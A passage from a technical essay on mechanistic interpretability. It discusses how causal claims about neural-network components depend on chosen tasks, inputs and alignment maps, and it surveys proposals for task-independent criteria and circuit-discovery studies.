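A second circuit gives the same answers but computes them differently. Its variable D1 is also XNOR(A1, A2), but D1 has no effect on the output. The circuit computes the final answer from all four inputs in a single step and stores it in D2, which the output copies. No variable in this circuit stores whether A3 matches A4.

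Yet a translation turns the second circuit into the first. Let B1 = D1 and B2 = XNOR(D1, D2). If D1 is 1, the final answer equals the second comparison, and if D1 is 0, it is the opposite. The formula therefore always recovers the second comparison, and the translation loses no information.

With the inputs 1, 1, 1, 0, for example, the first pair matches and the second doesn't, so the output is 0. An intervention that sets B1 to 0 and keeps B2 at 0 should change the output to 1.

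| What the experimenter does to the second circuit | D1 | D2 | B1 | B2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Changes D1 alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Carries out the translated intervention | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Changing D1 alone doesn't work, because the output ignores D1 and the decoded value of B2 flips as a side effect. To set B1 to 0 on every input, the experimenter must fix D1 at 0 and make D2 equal 1 whenever A3 and A4 differ. To set B1 to 1, they must fix D1 at 1 and make D2 equal 1 whenever A3 and A4 match. (The paper mistakenly presents this second pair of changes as the way to set B1 to 0.) If the experimenter has already fixed B2, the intervention on B1 must set D2 to a constant instead. With that adjustment, the experimenter can make the two interventions in either order.

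So the second circuit implements the algorithm relative to a class that includes this translation, but not relative to one that allows only grouping. Both statements are true, and anyone can check them. But the more permissive class has the same drawback as in the XOR example, because the separate comparison of A3 with A4 comes from the experimenter's new rule for D2.

### Accepting triviality

If C contains every possible translation, then by the theorem of Sutter and colleagues, a network that meets the theorem's assumptions implements every algorithm that solves its task. Geiger, Harding and Icard accept this. They argue that even a contrived translation lets the experimenter change the algorithm's variables one at a time in the network, with exactly the effects the algorithm specifies. If causal explanation is about control and what would have happened under other conditions, they see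 no grounds for denying that the network implements the algorithm.

They deny that every true claim of implementation explains something. Such a translation would satisfy someone who cared only about one fixed list of inputs and outputs, for one network at one moment, but researchers almost never want only that. They have seen a small sample of the network's behaviour and want to know how it will act on new inputs or after further training, in a task whose boundaries are vague. A translation that doesn't match how the network works will give them little help with this.

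This is a reasonable division of labour, but it only replaces the question of which maps are allowed with the question of which maps serve the purpose, and the paper offers no general answer to that. It suggests that the right restriction may differ between brains and artificial networks, and from task to task. It also offers some reassurance that contrived maps are hard to find, stating that reversible neural networks could not learn them. That claim is too strong, because Sutter and colleagues got perfect scores from such networks on untrained Pythia models.

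### Stating the question in published work

If causal claims are relative to choices, papers ought to state the choices. Two proposals from 2026 would make this a norm.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that the strength of a claim must match the evidence for it. They use computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder, which has three rungs: what correlates with what, what changes under an intervention, and what would have happened in a particular case if things had been different. Evidence from one rung doesn't justify a claim on a higher one. For example, if a probe can predict a model's refusals of harmful requests from a layer's activations, a researcher may say that refusal is decodable there. If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, the researcher may claim that effect for the conditions tested. Neither result shows that the researcher has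 found *the* refusal mechanism, because other parts of the model might produce the same effect.

The paper is particularly useful on steering, in which a researcher adds a vector to the activations to push the model towards some behaviour. A vector that reliably produces refusals lets the researcher control refusal. The further claim that the model represents refusal along that vector implies that the model's own computation uses it. This needs more evidence, because the vector might mix several concepts.

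Joshi and colleagues also point out that different purposes require different degrees of precision. Classification requires only a description of the activations in which a flat boundary can separate the two classes. Steering requires the right group of directions, and editing a single piece of knowledge requires the individual direction. Two descriptions may therefore be interchangeable for classification but not for editing.

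A pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers found that roughly half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. The annotators assigned verbs to rungs, so "encodes" might count as a claim about the highest rung even if its author meant something modest. The paper attributes these gaps between claim and evidence to unsettled terminology, not to unreliable findings.

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, want papers to disclose their identification assumptions, the conditions under which the evidence singles out the claimed cause. Under their proposal, a paper would do five things:

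- state in the abstract whether it makes a causal claim
- name the strategy that supports the claim
- list the assumptions in a numbered section, with the evidence for each
- test each core assumption, show how sensitive the conclusions are to it, or state what finding would count against it
- discuss how the conclusions would change if key assumptions failed

For the circuit that Wang and colleagues described in GPT-2 small, the list would include the assumptions that the circuit contains every route by which the model does the task, that patching doesn't activate a parallel route, and that the difference between the two names' logits captures the behaviour.

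Lin and Liu support the proposal with two audits. In the first, one coder read ten well-known papers. None had a dedicated section on identification assumptions, six discussed some of them, and four stated none. Five treated a score such as faithfulness as support in itself for the causal claim, and another three did so in part. But Lin and Liu picked the papers deliberately, so these counts are not estimates for the whole field.

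In the second audit, two coders assessed 30 papers using only abstracts and basic details such as title and venue. They also found no dedicated sections, and between 19 and 26 papers that substituted a score for an argument, depending on how the coders' disagreements were resolved. The first finding is much weaker than it sounds, since an abstract would rarely reveal whether the main text has such a section. The coders also agreed poorly on whether a paper disclosed assumptions at all, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.26, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But the case for disclosure doesn't depend on these numbers. If the truth of a claim depends on a baseline or a class of maps, a reader who doesn't know which one the researcher used can't tell what the claim is.

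### Relative and subjective

A more radical argument in forum discussions of interpretability is that every causal variable is a subjective choice, and that no formal method can change this. Causal inference starts with variables already defined, so it cannot supply them or check that they mean what their names suggest. The epidemiologist Miguel Hernán made the related point that the question of whether obesity causes death has no clear meaning until someone specifies how, and over what period, a person's weight would change. Similarly, a claim that an attention head makes a model truthful depends on what counts as truthful, which a person ultimately has to judge by looking at examples. The proposed remedy is to define each variable in ordinary language, have people label a sample by hand, and publish the labelling procedure along with the code.

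In this argument, "subjective" describes how an analyst arrives at a question, and "relative" describes how the answer depends on that question. Joshi and colleagues illustrate the distinction with two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. Anyone can tell them apart with a magnet, but not by looking at them or weighing them. The filing is magnetised whichever tool someone chooses, although the choice determines whether the difference shows up.

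The two positions are therefore compatible. Two analysts who use the same sentences, algorithm, map and cutoff will get the same interchange intervention accuracy, whatever they think of the question. The forum argument is about the step from that number to a description in words, and it is stronger for some features than for others. Analysts can tell from the text whether the repeated name came first or second in a sentence, but they often can't tell whether an answer was honest, so a feature for honesty needs the hand-labelling much more than a feature for position does. Even for honesty, that remedy relies on judgements that other people can repeat and dispute, so "subjective" is a rather strong word for them.

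### Can the view support "the network represents P"?

Researchers often drop the qualifications and say simply that a network represents some property P. Geiger, Harding and Icard adopt three conditions for such a claim. An internal state R represents P, *in the context of a given task*, if

- R carries information about P
- the system uses that information to perform the task
- R can misrepresent P

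In the first XNOR circuit, B2 meets all three conditions. Its value tracks whether A3 and A4 match, the output depends on that value, and an experimenter can make the output wrong by setting B2 to "different" when A3 and A4 match.

The first two conditions fit the relative view well, because a probe can test for information and an intervention can test for use, on stated inputs and for a stated behaviour. The translation is less straightforward in the second XNOR circuit, where no single stored value corresponds to the second comparison. Geiger, Harding and Icard suggest that the operation that puts the circuit into the relevant state carries the content, but this is far from what most people mean by a representation.

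Misrepresentation is harder to account for. Suppose a network performs the task correctly except that it treats one particular pair of different faces as the same. An analyst could say that it computes sameness and makes a mistake on this pair, or that it computes a slightly different property, "the same, or this particular pair", and makes no mistake. The second description fits the network's causal behaviour better, so an analyst who says the network made a mistake has to prefer the description that fits less well. There may be good reasons to do so, since the first description is simpler and further training might correct the mistake. But interchange interventions alone don't provide those reasons, and an analyst who always chose the description with the best causal fit would never conclude that the network had made a mistake.

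So the relative view supports "for this task, on these inputs and under this class of maps, the network uses information about P". It supports "the network represents P" only with a reason to privilege some descriptions over others. Cummins's account suggests that people can safely leave out the qualifications when they share a background explanation. "The heart functions as a pump" sounds like a plain fact because everyone takes for granted the same explanation of how blood carries food and oxygen around the body. Researchers have no such shared background for a language model, whose heads may contribute to many behaviours besides the one an analyst tested.

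## The case for a criterion that needs no chosen task

If causal roles are relative to a task, two analysts with different questions may divide the same network into different parts, and both may be right. Some researchers find this unsatisfactory because a trained network has the same weights and training history whether an analyst is studying how it handles pronouns or brackets. On this view, its parts should not depend on the analyst's question either, just as a car has the same gearbox whether a mechanic is investigating its speed or its fuel consumption.

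There are also practical reasons to want a criterion that needs no chosen task. According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), monitoring a model for a single kind of behaviour might only require understanding the model on a narrow range of tasks, but formal verification might require understanding it on all tasks. Someone who has explained how a model handles brackets and how it handles pronouns would also like to combine the two explanations, which is hard if each uses its own set of parts.

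The argument from fixed weights shows that the facts about the network don't depend on the analyst, but those facts may still allow more than one way to divide the network into parts. For example, Eberhardt's equivalent sets of variables all correctly describe the same fixed system. Anyone who proposes a task-independent criterion therefore needs a reason to prefer one description, and that reason has to come from the network or its training.

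### What such a criterion would have to do

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, divide a network's weights into parts and set four conditions on the result. None of them mentions a task, so they make a good starting list:

- The parts add up to the whole network.
- Each input needs as few parts as possible.
- The parts that an input needs still produce the right output when any selection of the other parts is present, at full or partial strength.
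- Each part is as simple as possible.

Only the simplicity condition rules out a decomposition that treats the whole network as a single part. This decomposition adds up to the original network, and no input needs more than one part, but it explains nothing.

The other bogus decomposition has a separate part for every training example, chosen so that this part alone reproduces the network's output on that example. One leftover part makes the parts add up to the correct total. Again, each input needs only one part. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that an analyst could build such a lookup table without examining the network's internals. The third condition rules this out, because the part made for one example would disturb the output on another when both were present.

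The third condition also lets us combine explanations. If one set of parts is enough for a sentence about brackets and another is enough for a sentence about pronouns, a network built from both sets should handle both sentences.

Given the arguments about circularity, the criterion also has to find variables that nobody has proposed and limit how far the analyst may re-describe the activations. A measure of simplicity could largely meet these requirements, but Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that they have no principled, general measure of how simple a part's computation is.

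### Making the training objective the task

The most direct proposal keeps the causal-role test and lets training settle what the behaviour is. The inputs are the training distribution D. The metric is the training loss, which for a language model is the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the token that actually comes next. The effect of setting an activation h to the value c is then the rise in loss:

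Δ(h, c) = average over D of [ log p(next token) − log p(next token | do(h = c)) ]

This removes the analyst's choice of sentences. It also has a rationale, since gradient descent shaped the weights by lowering this loss.

Averaging the rise in loss over the training data gives common behaviour more weight than rare behaviour. Suppose that a variable h records whether a bracket is open, which is true at 1% of positions, and that the experimenter replaces its value with the value from another position chosen at random. The replacement changes h only about 2% of the time (2 × 0.01 × 0.99). Even if each change raises the loss by 5, the average rise is only 0.1. A variable whose replacement raises the loss by 0.1 at every position would get the same score. Whoever sets the cutoff therefore decides whether rare abilities count.

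Small differences in loss can also correspond to large differences in training compute. The language model that Bushnaq and colleagues studied has 67 million parameters and a validation loss of 2.71. When they kept only the parts with an estimated importance above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, the loss rose to 3.02, a level the original model had reached after 8% of its training compute.

The loss can even miss a change in behaviour altogether. Suppose that two words follow a phrase equally often, and the network gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. If an intervention reverses these numbers, the average loss stays the same, although the network now prefers the other word. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, does register the change:

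0.6 × log(0.6/0.4) + 0.4 × log(0.4/0.6) = 0.2 × log 1.5 ≈ 0.08

Bushnaq and colleagues use KL divergence to compare outputs in their decomposition. The "task" is then everything the network does on its training data, including its mistakes. KL divergence seems a better choice than the loss, because the aim is to explain the network, not the text it learned from.

An analyst who adopts this proposal still needs a candidate algorithm, an alignment map and a replacement value. A model trained on web text and then on examples of helpful answers has two training distributions, and someone has to decide how to weigh them.

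### Requiring a match in many environments

Another approach gives no distribution special status. In causal abstraction theory, an environment is a probability distribution over a system's external inputs. For a language model, the environment is roughly the source of its input texts.

A description can match a system in one environment by accident. Suppose a network outputs the XOR of two bits, and the second bit is a fair coin flip. A rival model ignores the first bit and outputs its own fair coin flip. It predicts the right distribution of outputs, even when an experimenter sets the first bit, because the XOR of any bit with a fair coin flip is another fair coin flip. But if the second bit is always 0, the network's output equals the first bit, and the rival model's predictions are wrong.

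*Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar, 2026) describes an earlier remedy by Beckers and Halpern, called a uniform transformation, which requires the match to hold for every distribution of the detailed system's inputs. Some of those distributions put all their weight on a single input, so a description of a deterministic network has to be right on each input separately. Interchange interventions would also expose the coin-flipping model because they compare runs one at a time, but they test only the inputs that the analyst samples.

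Checking every environment is infeasible for a system of any size. Felekis, Damoulas and Giampouras (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions*, propose a middle course. Write L_i(ρ) for the distribution of the detailed system's states in environment ρ under intervention i. Write H_j(σ) for the same thing in the simple model, where σ is its environment and j is the intervention that corresponds to i. Let τ be the map from detailed states to simple ones. The condition is

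τ(L_i(ρ)) = H_j(σ), for all environments ρ and σ in a chosen set and all interventions i in a chosen set

Matching interventions must give matching distributions. Felekis and colleagues present ordinary exact abstraction, which fixes one environment for each model, and uniform abstraction as the two extremes of this scheme.

The condition is stricter than it looks. It pairs every ρ in the set with every σ, so it can hold exactly only if the summary has the same distribution in all the detailed environments. A uniform transformation avoids this by letting σ depend on ρ. In practice Felekis and colleagues do not look for an exact match. They search for the linear map T with the smallest error in the worst environment near the data:

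minimise over T the maximum, over environments within distance ε of the data, of the average error across interventions

The distance here is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another.

In two linear simulations, the robust method was slightly less accurate than a map trained with ε = 0 when the test data resembled the training data, but its error grew more slowly as the test data became noisier. On images of coloured digits with noise added throughout, the map trained with ε = 0 had an error of about 22,200. The robust method had an error of 215 with the theoretically recommended ε and 48 with the best ε tried.

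The choice of ε can also reverse the result. In a simulated model of lung cancer diagnosis, Felekis and colleagues deliberately mismatched some of the interventions. With the recommended ε, the robust method did worse than the ordinary one (459 against 306, where lower is better). With the best ε, it roughly matched it (304).

This proposal allows a wider range of inputs, but the analyst still decides which environments and interventions are relevant, so the criterion is not fully task-independent. Using the method also requires knowing each model's causal graph and which interventions correspond across models. Felekis and colleagues did not test it on a language model.

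Saulus and colleagues instead remove the need to choose a candidate algorithm. They assume that the neurons affect one another only through a small number of hidden factors, and prove that a model of these factors is then a uniform transformation of the neurons. To make the factors identifiable, they also assume that each factor has at least one neuron that influences no other factor and at least one that no other factor influences. Without an assumption like this, an analyst could split a factor in two and leave every neuron's behaviour unchanged.

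They tried the method on five small networks trained to tell whether a number is divisible by 6. It learned three factors from 96 neurons without anyone proposing what they were. On a measure of dependence from 0 to 1, the factors' average score was 0.72 with the expected concepts, such as divisibility by 2, and 0.07 with irrelevant ones, such as divisibility by 7. The match with divisibility by 3 was weak, at 0.32, which may mean that the networks used another strategy. This is progress on finding variables that nobody has proposed, but the researchers still had to set the number of factors, and each network was trained on only one task.

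### Keeping what survives re-description

A third proposal is to count as real only what stays the same when someone re-describes the activations. In *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger work out what this criterion would preserve. They start with coordinates already divided into blocks, where each high-level variable depends on one block and an intervention overwrites a whole block. They call an abstraction with this structure constructive.

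Some changes of description are clearly harmless. An analyst may replace a block's contents with any invertible function of that block alone. They may also apply a compatible permutation, moving coordinates to positions that can hold the same values and keeping track of which coordinates belong together.

The theorem states that these are the only changes that are always safe. Let T be any invertible re-description. Every constructive abstraction built on the given blocks survives T, with the moved blocks as its new blocks, if and only if

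T = σ ∘ D

where D acts within each block separately and σ is a compatible permutation. To survive, each high-level variable must still depend on one block, and setting it must still mean writing fixed values into that block. The re-description that made a copying layer seem to hold an XOR fails this test, because a fixed value for one of the original bits becomes an instruction to copy another coordinate.

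The guarantee covers all abstractions on the blocks, so a forbidden change may still spare a particular one. Take the blocks (x1, x2) and (x3, x4), and suppose that the high-level variables are x1 XOR x2 and x3 XOR x4. Replacing x1 with x1 XOR x3, and x2 with x2 XOR x3, mixes the blocks. But x3 cancels out:

(x1 XOR x3) XOR (x2 XOR x3) = x1 XOR x2

The first high-level variable is unaffected. An abstraction that kept the full contents of each block would not survive.

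The theorem gives a good reason not to attach meaning to individual axes inside a block. It doesn't help to find the blocks, which Zaghw and colleagues take as given. If an analyst draws the boundaries in the wrong places, the theorem applies equally well to the wrong blocks. If the whole layer is one block, every invertible re-description is allowed, so invariance alone excludes nothing. A task-independent criterion would need to supply the boundaries.

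### Treating equivalent explanations as one mechanism

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) group explanations instead of activations. They count two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. A mechanism could then be a whole class of equivalent interpretations, so it wouldn't matter which one an analyst wrote down.

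One method tests whether two networks share a mechanism without describing that mechanism. It makes variants of each network by altering components that don't affect the behaviour, then checks whether the network's internal representations are more similar to those of its own variants than to those of the other network. The networks' "congruity" is 0 if their own variants are always closer, and near 1 if they are closer only about half the time, which makes the two networks indistinguishable by this measure.

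The test did well where the answer was known. Sun and Toneva wrote six algorithms that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, and made 100 networks for each. The four algorithms that sort the list had an average congruity of 0.43 with one another, but only 0.01 with the two that look for duplicates by counting. On indirect object identification, average congruity was 0.73 within the Pythia family, 0.92 within the GPT-2 family, and 0.13 between the two. This agrees with earlier studies in which the two families used different circuits.

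The procedure still depends heavily on a task. To make variants for indirect object identification, Sun and Toneva replaced the activations of heads outside the circuits that other researchers had found for that task with activations from sentences in which the names were swapped. The analyst therefore chooses the behaviour, inputs and replacement values before making any comparison.

They also fix how detailed an interpretation may be, and they prove that some such restriction is necessary. Without one, any two networks that give the same outputs on a task would count as having the same mechanism, even if they work differently inside. An analyst could describe each network as a single step from input to output, which would make the two descriptions identical. Alternatively, the analyst could build a third network that runs both side by side and averages their outputs, and both original networks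 would be correct abstractions of it.

### Taking the units from the weights

The remaining proposal is to look for units in the weights, either by finding the directions that later layers respond to most strongly or by decomposing the weights themselves, as Bushnaq and colleagues do. The analyst does not have to propose an algorithm in advance, but still needs a rule for what counts as a strong response or a simple part.

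The table compares the proposals on the five choices. "Open" means that the analyst still has to choose.

| Proposal | Behaviour and metric | Inputs | Algorithm | Alignment map | Replacement value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training objective as the task | Fixed, except for the cutoff | Training data | Open | Open | Open |
| Match in many environments | Open | Wider, but the range is open | Open | Learned, among linear maps | Open |
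| Learned factors | Not needed | Open | Learned, for a set number of factors | Learned | Open |
| Invariance under re-description | Open | Open | Any that fits the blocks | Free within blocks, but the blocks are open | Open |
| Classes of equivalent explanations | Open | Open | Not needed, but the level of detail is open | Open | Open |
| Parameter decomposition | Fixed, except for the cutoff | Training data | Not needed | Learned, given a measure of simplicity | A range of weakened weights |

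### Whether a causal test can do without a contrast

The last column raises a more basic objection. A causal effect is a difference between two states, so every test must compare the actual value with another value. If choosing that other value amounts to choosing a question, every causal criterion depends on the analyst's question.

A derivative still depends on a contrast, though a very small one, because it measures how the output responds to a tiny change in h. If h has several coordinates, the analyst also has to pick a direction for the change. A derivative can also mislead about larger changes. Bushnaq and colleagues note that when an attention head already attends almost entirely to one token, gradients through it tend to understate the effect of removing an earlier part of the network.

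Considering all possible values at once doesn't work either, because an average over values needs weights and a worst case needs limits. Bushnaq and colleagues use a worst case in which each part that an input supposedly doesn't need can have any strength from zero to full, and an optimiser searches for the most damaging combination. After 20 steps, the KL divergence from the original model was 0.83, and after 320 steps it was 40.2. So some combinations of supposedly unneeded parts change the model's output a great deal.

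They suggest that a decomposition should be robust enough for the ablations people realistically expect to perform, rather than for every such attack, because an optimiser can exploit random interference from parts that hardly ever matter. This is sensible, but it makes the criterion depend on the analyst's purposes again. Working on weights does, as they say, avoid the need to choose a baseline in activation space, but a test that weakens part of the weights still compares the trained network with an altered one.

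The objection is therefore right that a contrast is unavoidable. It doesn't follow that the analyst has to invent one, because the training data can supply it. Draw two inputs x and x′ independently from the training distribution D, and define

E(h) = average over x and x′ of KL( M(x) ‖ M(x | do(h = h(x′))) )

This measures how much the network's predictions change, on average, when h is replaced with its value from another training text. The analyst doesn't name a behaviour or pick a value by hand, so two analysts with the same network, data and h will get the same number.

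The analyst must still choose how to pair the inputs. Random pairs often create combinations of activations that never occur in normal use, and the network's response to them may reveal little about how it usually works. Pairing each text with a similar one reduces this problem, but the analyst then has to decide what counts as similar.

An earlier version of the same model can also serve as the contrast. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest decomposing the difference between a model's weights before and after fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples).

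The contrast is harder to settle when a feature is a concept that many different activations can express. Zaghw and colleagues set a concept to a new value in small autoencoders, networks that compress and reconstruct data. Many settings of the block corresponded to that value, so they chose the one nearest to the block's current contents. This worked well, and the edits carried over to four other autoencoders with little error. But the rule for choosing a setting did not come from the high-level model, and another rule would have selected different activations.

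A causal criterion therefore needs a contrast, but in a limited sense it can do without a chosen task. E(h) needs no chosen task, but it measures only how much a given variable matters. An analyst can compute it for a neuron, for any direction in a layer, or for one coordinate of a contrived re-description. To pick out features, the criterion would also have to determine which of these candidates are units, and none of the proposals yet does so without a choice of blocks, level of detail or measure of simplicity.

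## How the chosen behaviour and inputs change which components pass

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) used neuroscience methods to study the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I, which engineers understand completely. They simulated it running three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Then they removed its 3,510 transistors one at a time and checked whether each game would still start.

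Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Removing any one of the remaining 385 stopped only one or two games. A transistor needed only for Donkey Kong passes the causal test if the chosen behaviour is "starts Donkey Kong" but fails if it is "starts Pitfall". A researcher might wrongly conclude that such a transistor is specialised for Donkey Kong.

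Jonas and Kording call this finding "grossly misleading". The transistors implement simple functions, such as adding binary digits, and are not specialised for any game. Presumably a game depends on a particular transistor because its program uses an operation or combination of values that the other two games don't. A fourth game that used the same operation would stop too. The measurement is correct, but labelling the transistor by the game in which someone noticed its effect doesn't describe what the transistor does.

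On the relative view, "necessary for Donkey Kong, given these three games" can be a complete and true claim. Someone who wants a task-independent criterion is looking for a description like "part of an adder", which applies whatever program is running. The disagreement about language models is whether a component that passes for one task also has a role that doesn't depend on the task.

### Circuits for six tasks

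Li and Subramani (*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, 2026) looked for circuits for six tasks in five models with 2.6 to 4 billion parameters. The tasks were two-digit addition, true-or-false logic, indirect object identification, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and an easy and a hard set of school science questions. For each task, they extracted circuits from 1,000 examples and measured accuracy on another 200.

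Patching each component separately would have been slow, so they used two methods that estimate every component's effect at once. EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients) multiplies the change in a component's activation between the clean and corrupted prompts by the slope of the metric, which here is the log-probability of the right answer:

score = (corrupted activation − clean activation) × average slope

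For example, if an activation is 2 on the clean prompt and 5 on the corrupted one, and the log-probability falls by 0.4 for each unit the activation increases, the estimated effect of patching is 3 × (−0.4) = −1.2. EAP-IG averages the slope over five points on the path between the two prompts, because the slope at a single point can be close to zero even when a large change in the activation would affect the output. RelP (relevance patching) also multiplies a difference by a slope, but calculates the slope with modified rules that hold some quantities fixed, including the attention patterns.

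The circuit for a single example consisted of the 10% of components with the highest scores. The task's circuit then consisted of the components that appeared in at least half of the example circuits. Li and Subramani took three measurements:

- Reuse is the average share of an example's circuit that also belongs to the task's circuit.
- Necessity is the extra accuracy the model loses when the experimenter sets the task circuit to zero instead of a random set of the same size and mix of component types. It is a fraction of the model's normal accuracy.
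- The specificity gap is the accuracy a task loses when the experimenter removes its own circuit, minus its average loss when they remove the circuits of the other five tasks.

They did this first for whole attention heads and MLP blocks, and then for individual neurons inside the MLP blocks.

| | Components, EAP-IG | Components, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuse (median) | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
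| Necessity (mean) | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Specificity gap (mean, percentage points) | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |

Circuits made of whole components were much the same from one example to the next. But under EAP-IG, removing the addition circuit hurt addition about as much as removing the circuit for science questions did. In circuits made of neurons, removing a task's own neurons hurt that task far more than removing another task's did, but those neurons made up only about 4% of the circuit for a typical example. The pattern also held when the experimenters replaced activations with averages instead of zeros.

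The EAP-IG component circuits passed a demanding causal test on most tasks, since removing them did much more harm than removing random components. But they were no more necessary for the task under study than for the other five, which a researcher who tested only one task would have missed.

### How much of the overlap comes from the size of the units

The result for whole components is partly due to the MLP blocks being few and large. Gemma 2 2B has 234 components, of which 26 are MLP blocks, so an example's circuit has room for about 24 components. EAP-IG scored the MLP blocks so highly that they filled between 20 and 24 of these places on average, depending on the task. Any two circuits that each contain 22 of the 26 blocks must share at least 18, regardless of the tasks, and a model can hardly do anything without most of its MLP blocks.

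This can't be the whole explanation, because in the Llama and Qwen models the specificity gap was close to zero even though attention heads made up more than half of each task circuit. But these circuits also contained most of the MLP blocks, so the blocks may have caused most of the damage and hidden more specific effects among the heads.

Li and Subramani partly tested this by splitting each pair of circuits into components they shared and components exclusive to one of them. On most tasks, removing the task's exclusive components hurt other tasks at least as much. Addition was an exception. Removing its exclusive components reduced accuracy by 95% on addition but only 25% on the other tasks. So at least one task depends on some whole components much more than the others do.

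Removing the neuron circuit for indirect object identification left accuracy on that task unchanged, possibly because the search covered only neurons in MLP blocks. The circuit that Wang and colleagues traced in GPT-2 small consists of attention heads. If the larger models also do the task mainly with attention heads, the search could not have found the important components.

The scoring method also mattered more than the task. EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an average Jaccard index (the number of items in both sets divided by the number in either) of 0.23, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks averaged 0.56. Someone who compared EAP-IG and RelP circuits for addition, without knowing where they came from, would probably conclude that they belonged to different tasks.

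RelP's circuits for whole components also had a necessity of only 0.11, so removing them did little more damage than removing random components. That makes their small specificity gap less informative, because a circuit that hardly matters to its own task can't matter much more to that task than to others.

Overlap between tasks is also hard to interpret. Li and Subramani cite an earlier study in which the circuit for indirect object identification in GPT-2 Medium shared 78% of its attention heads with the circuit for a task about coloured objects. In that study, the overlap was taken as evidence of a shared algorithm, but the heads might be ones that every task needs. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to all six task circuits. Fourteen were MLP blocks and three were attention heads. One of the heads attended to the marker at the start of the text 7.9 times as much as to the rest of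 the prompt, whatever the task, while the other two attended to words relevant to the task.

Of the components here, these last two heads may come closest to being part of an addition circuit. Li and Subramani acknowledge that models may develop computations that serve many behaviours, in which case circuits for different tasks should overlap. They find that the same components matter to several tasks, but their measurements don't show whether a component does the same thing in each.

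### Different circuits for one task

Conversely, changing the inputs may produce a different circuit even when the computation is the same. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, kept the task fixed and changed only how common the words were. Each prompt contained five random words, a target word, ten more random words, and then the first five again. Whether the words were rare or common, the model had to continue with the target word, which had followed those five words the first time.

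They divided words into four bands by how often they occurred in the training data, and added a control condition that sampled words in proportion to their frequency. For each condition, they extracted three circuits from each of five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, for a total of 75.

Their main method was ACDC (automated circuit discovery), which works on edges, the connections from one component's output to another's input. ACDC starts with every edge in place. For each edge in turn, it substitutes the signal from a corrupted prompt and removes the edge if the model's output changes by less than a set threshold. The remaining edges form the circuit. In the largest model, ACDC kept about 2.8% of 80,581 edges.

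The circuits depended on word frequency. In every model, two circuits from the same frequency band overlapped more than two from different bands, a statistically reliable difference. In all but the smallest model, the circuits for rarer words were also larger. But the effect was small compared with the variation between repeated runs. In the largest model, the average overlap was 0.385 within a band and 0.366 between bands. Only 21–27% of the edges from a given band appeared in all three of its circuits.

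Makou and colleagues then tested each circuit on words from the other bands. In the largest model, average accuracy was 0.88 on a circuit's own band and 0.86 on the others. The gap was at most about three percentage points in any model. Edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions formed a shared core, which recovered at least 99% of the full circuits' performance in every model except the smallest.

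The strict core, which contains only the edges that appeared in all five conditions, did much worse, recovering 14% of the full circuit's accuracy in the largest model. Requiring unanimous agreement therefore discards edges that the computation needs, probably because several edges would often work and ACDC can select any of them.

The circuits were not completely interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits for rarer words scored 92.1% on common words, while circuits for common words scored only 71.7% on rarer ones. Makou and colleagues attribute this to size, since the circuits for rarer words are larger and contain most of the edges in the circuits for common words. In a second task, subject-verb agreement, circuits for rarer words were not consistently larger, and circuits for common words transferred better in four of the five models. This supports their explanation, but a researcher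 who had only the circuit for common words would still lack edges that rarer words need.

Another of their tests is less convincing than it looks. They started with the strict core and added edges described as specific to one band, and found that the gain on other bands was 81–97% of the gain on that band. But in each model the gain on that band equals the whole gap between the strict core and the full circuit, and the paper reports elsewhere that edges unique to one band contribute almost nothing. The added edges therefore probably included many that two, three or four conditions share, which could be expected to help several bands.

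### Why a different circuit need not be a different mechanism

Redundancy can explain how the same computation yields different circuits. Suppose edges A and B carry the same information and either would be enough. On common words, ACDC tests A first and removes it, because the output changes little while B is still there. ACDC then has to keep B. On rarer words, removing A has a slightly larger effect, just above the threshold, so ACDC keeps A and removes B. The first circuit contains only B and the second only A, but either would work on both sets of words.

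The small difference in measured effect determined which edge ACDC kept, even if the network's use of A and B had not changed. Researchers have found similar non-uniqueness in toy networks small enough to search exhaustively. To claim that two circuits are different mechanisms, a researcher therefore needs to show that one fails where the other succeeds.

Such a transfer test is useful only if it can detect different mechanisms when they exist. As a positive control, Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on prompts that began with one of two cues. After the first cue, the model had to find an earlier occurrence of a word and copy what followed it. After the second, it had to ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised table.

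Seven models learned both rules. In six of them, removing the attention heads in the later layers impaired the copying rule but not the table rule, and removing the MLP blocks in those layers impaired the table rule but not the copying rule. The experimenters therefore knew before running ACDC that the two rules used different parts of the model. Circuits for the same rule had an average overlap of 0.789, and circuits for different rules had an average overlap of 0.211, compared with 0.141 expected from their sizes alone. When accuracy was measured as a choice between the two rules' answers, circuits scored 0.999 on their own rule and 0.577 on the other, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

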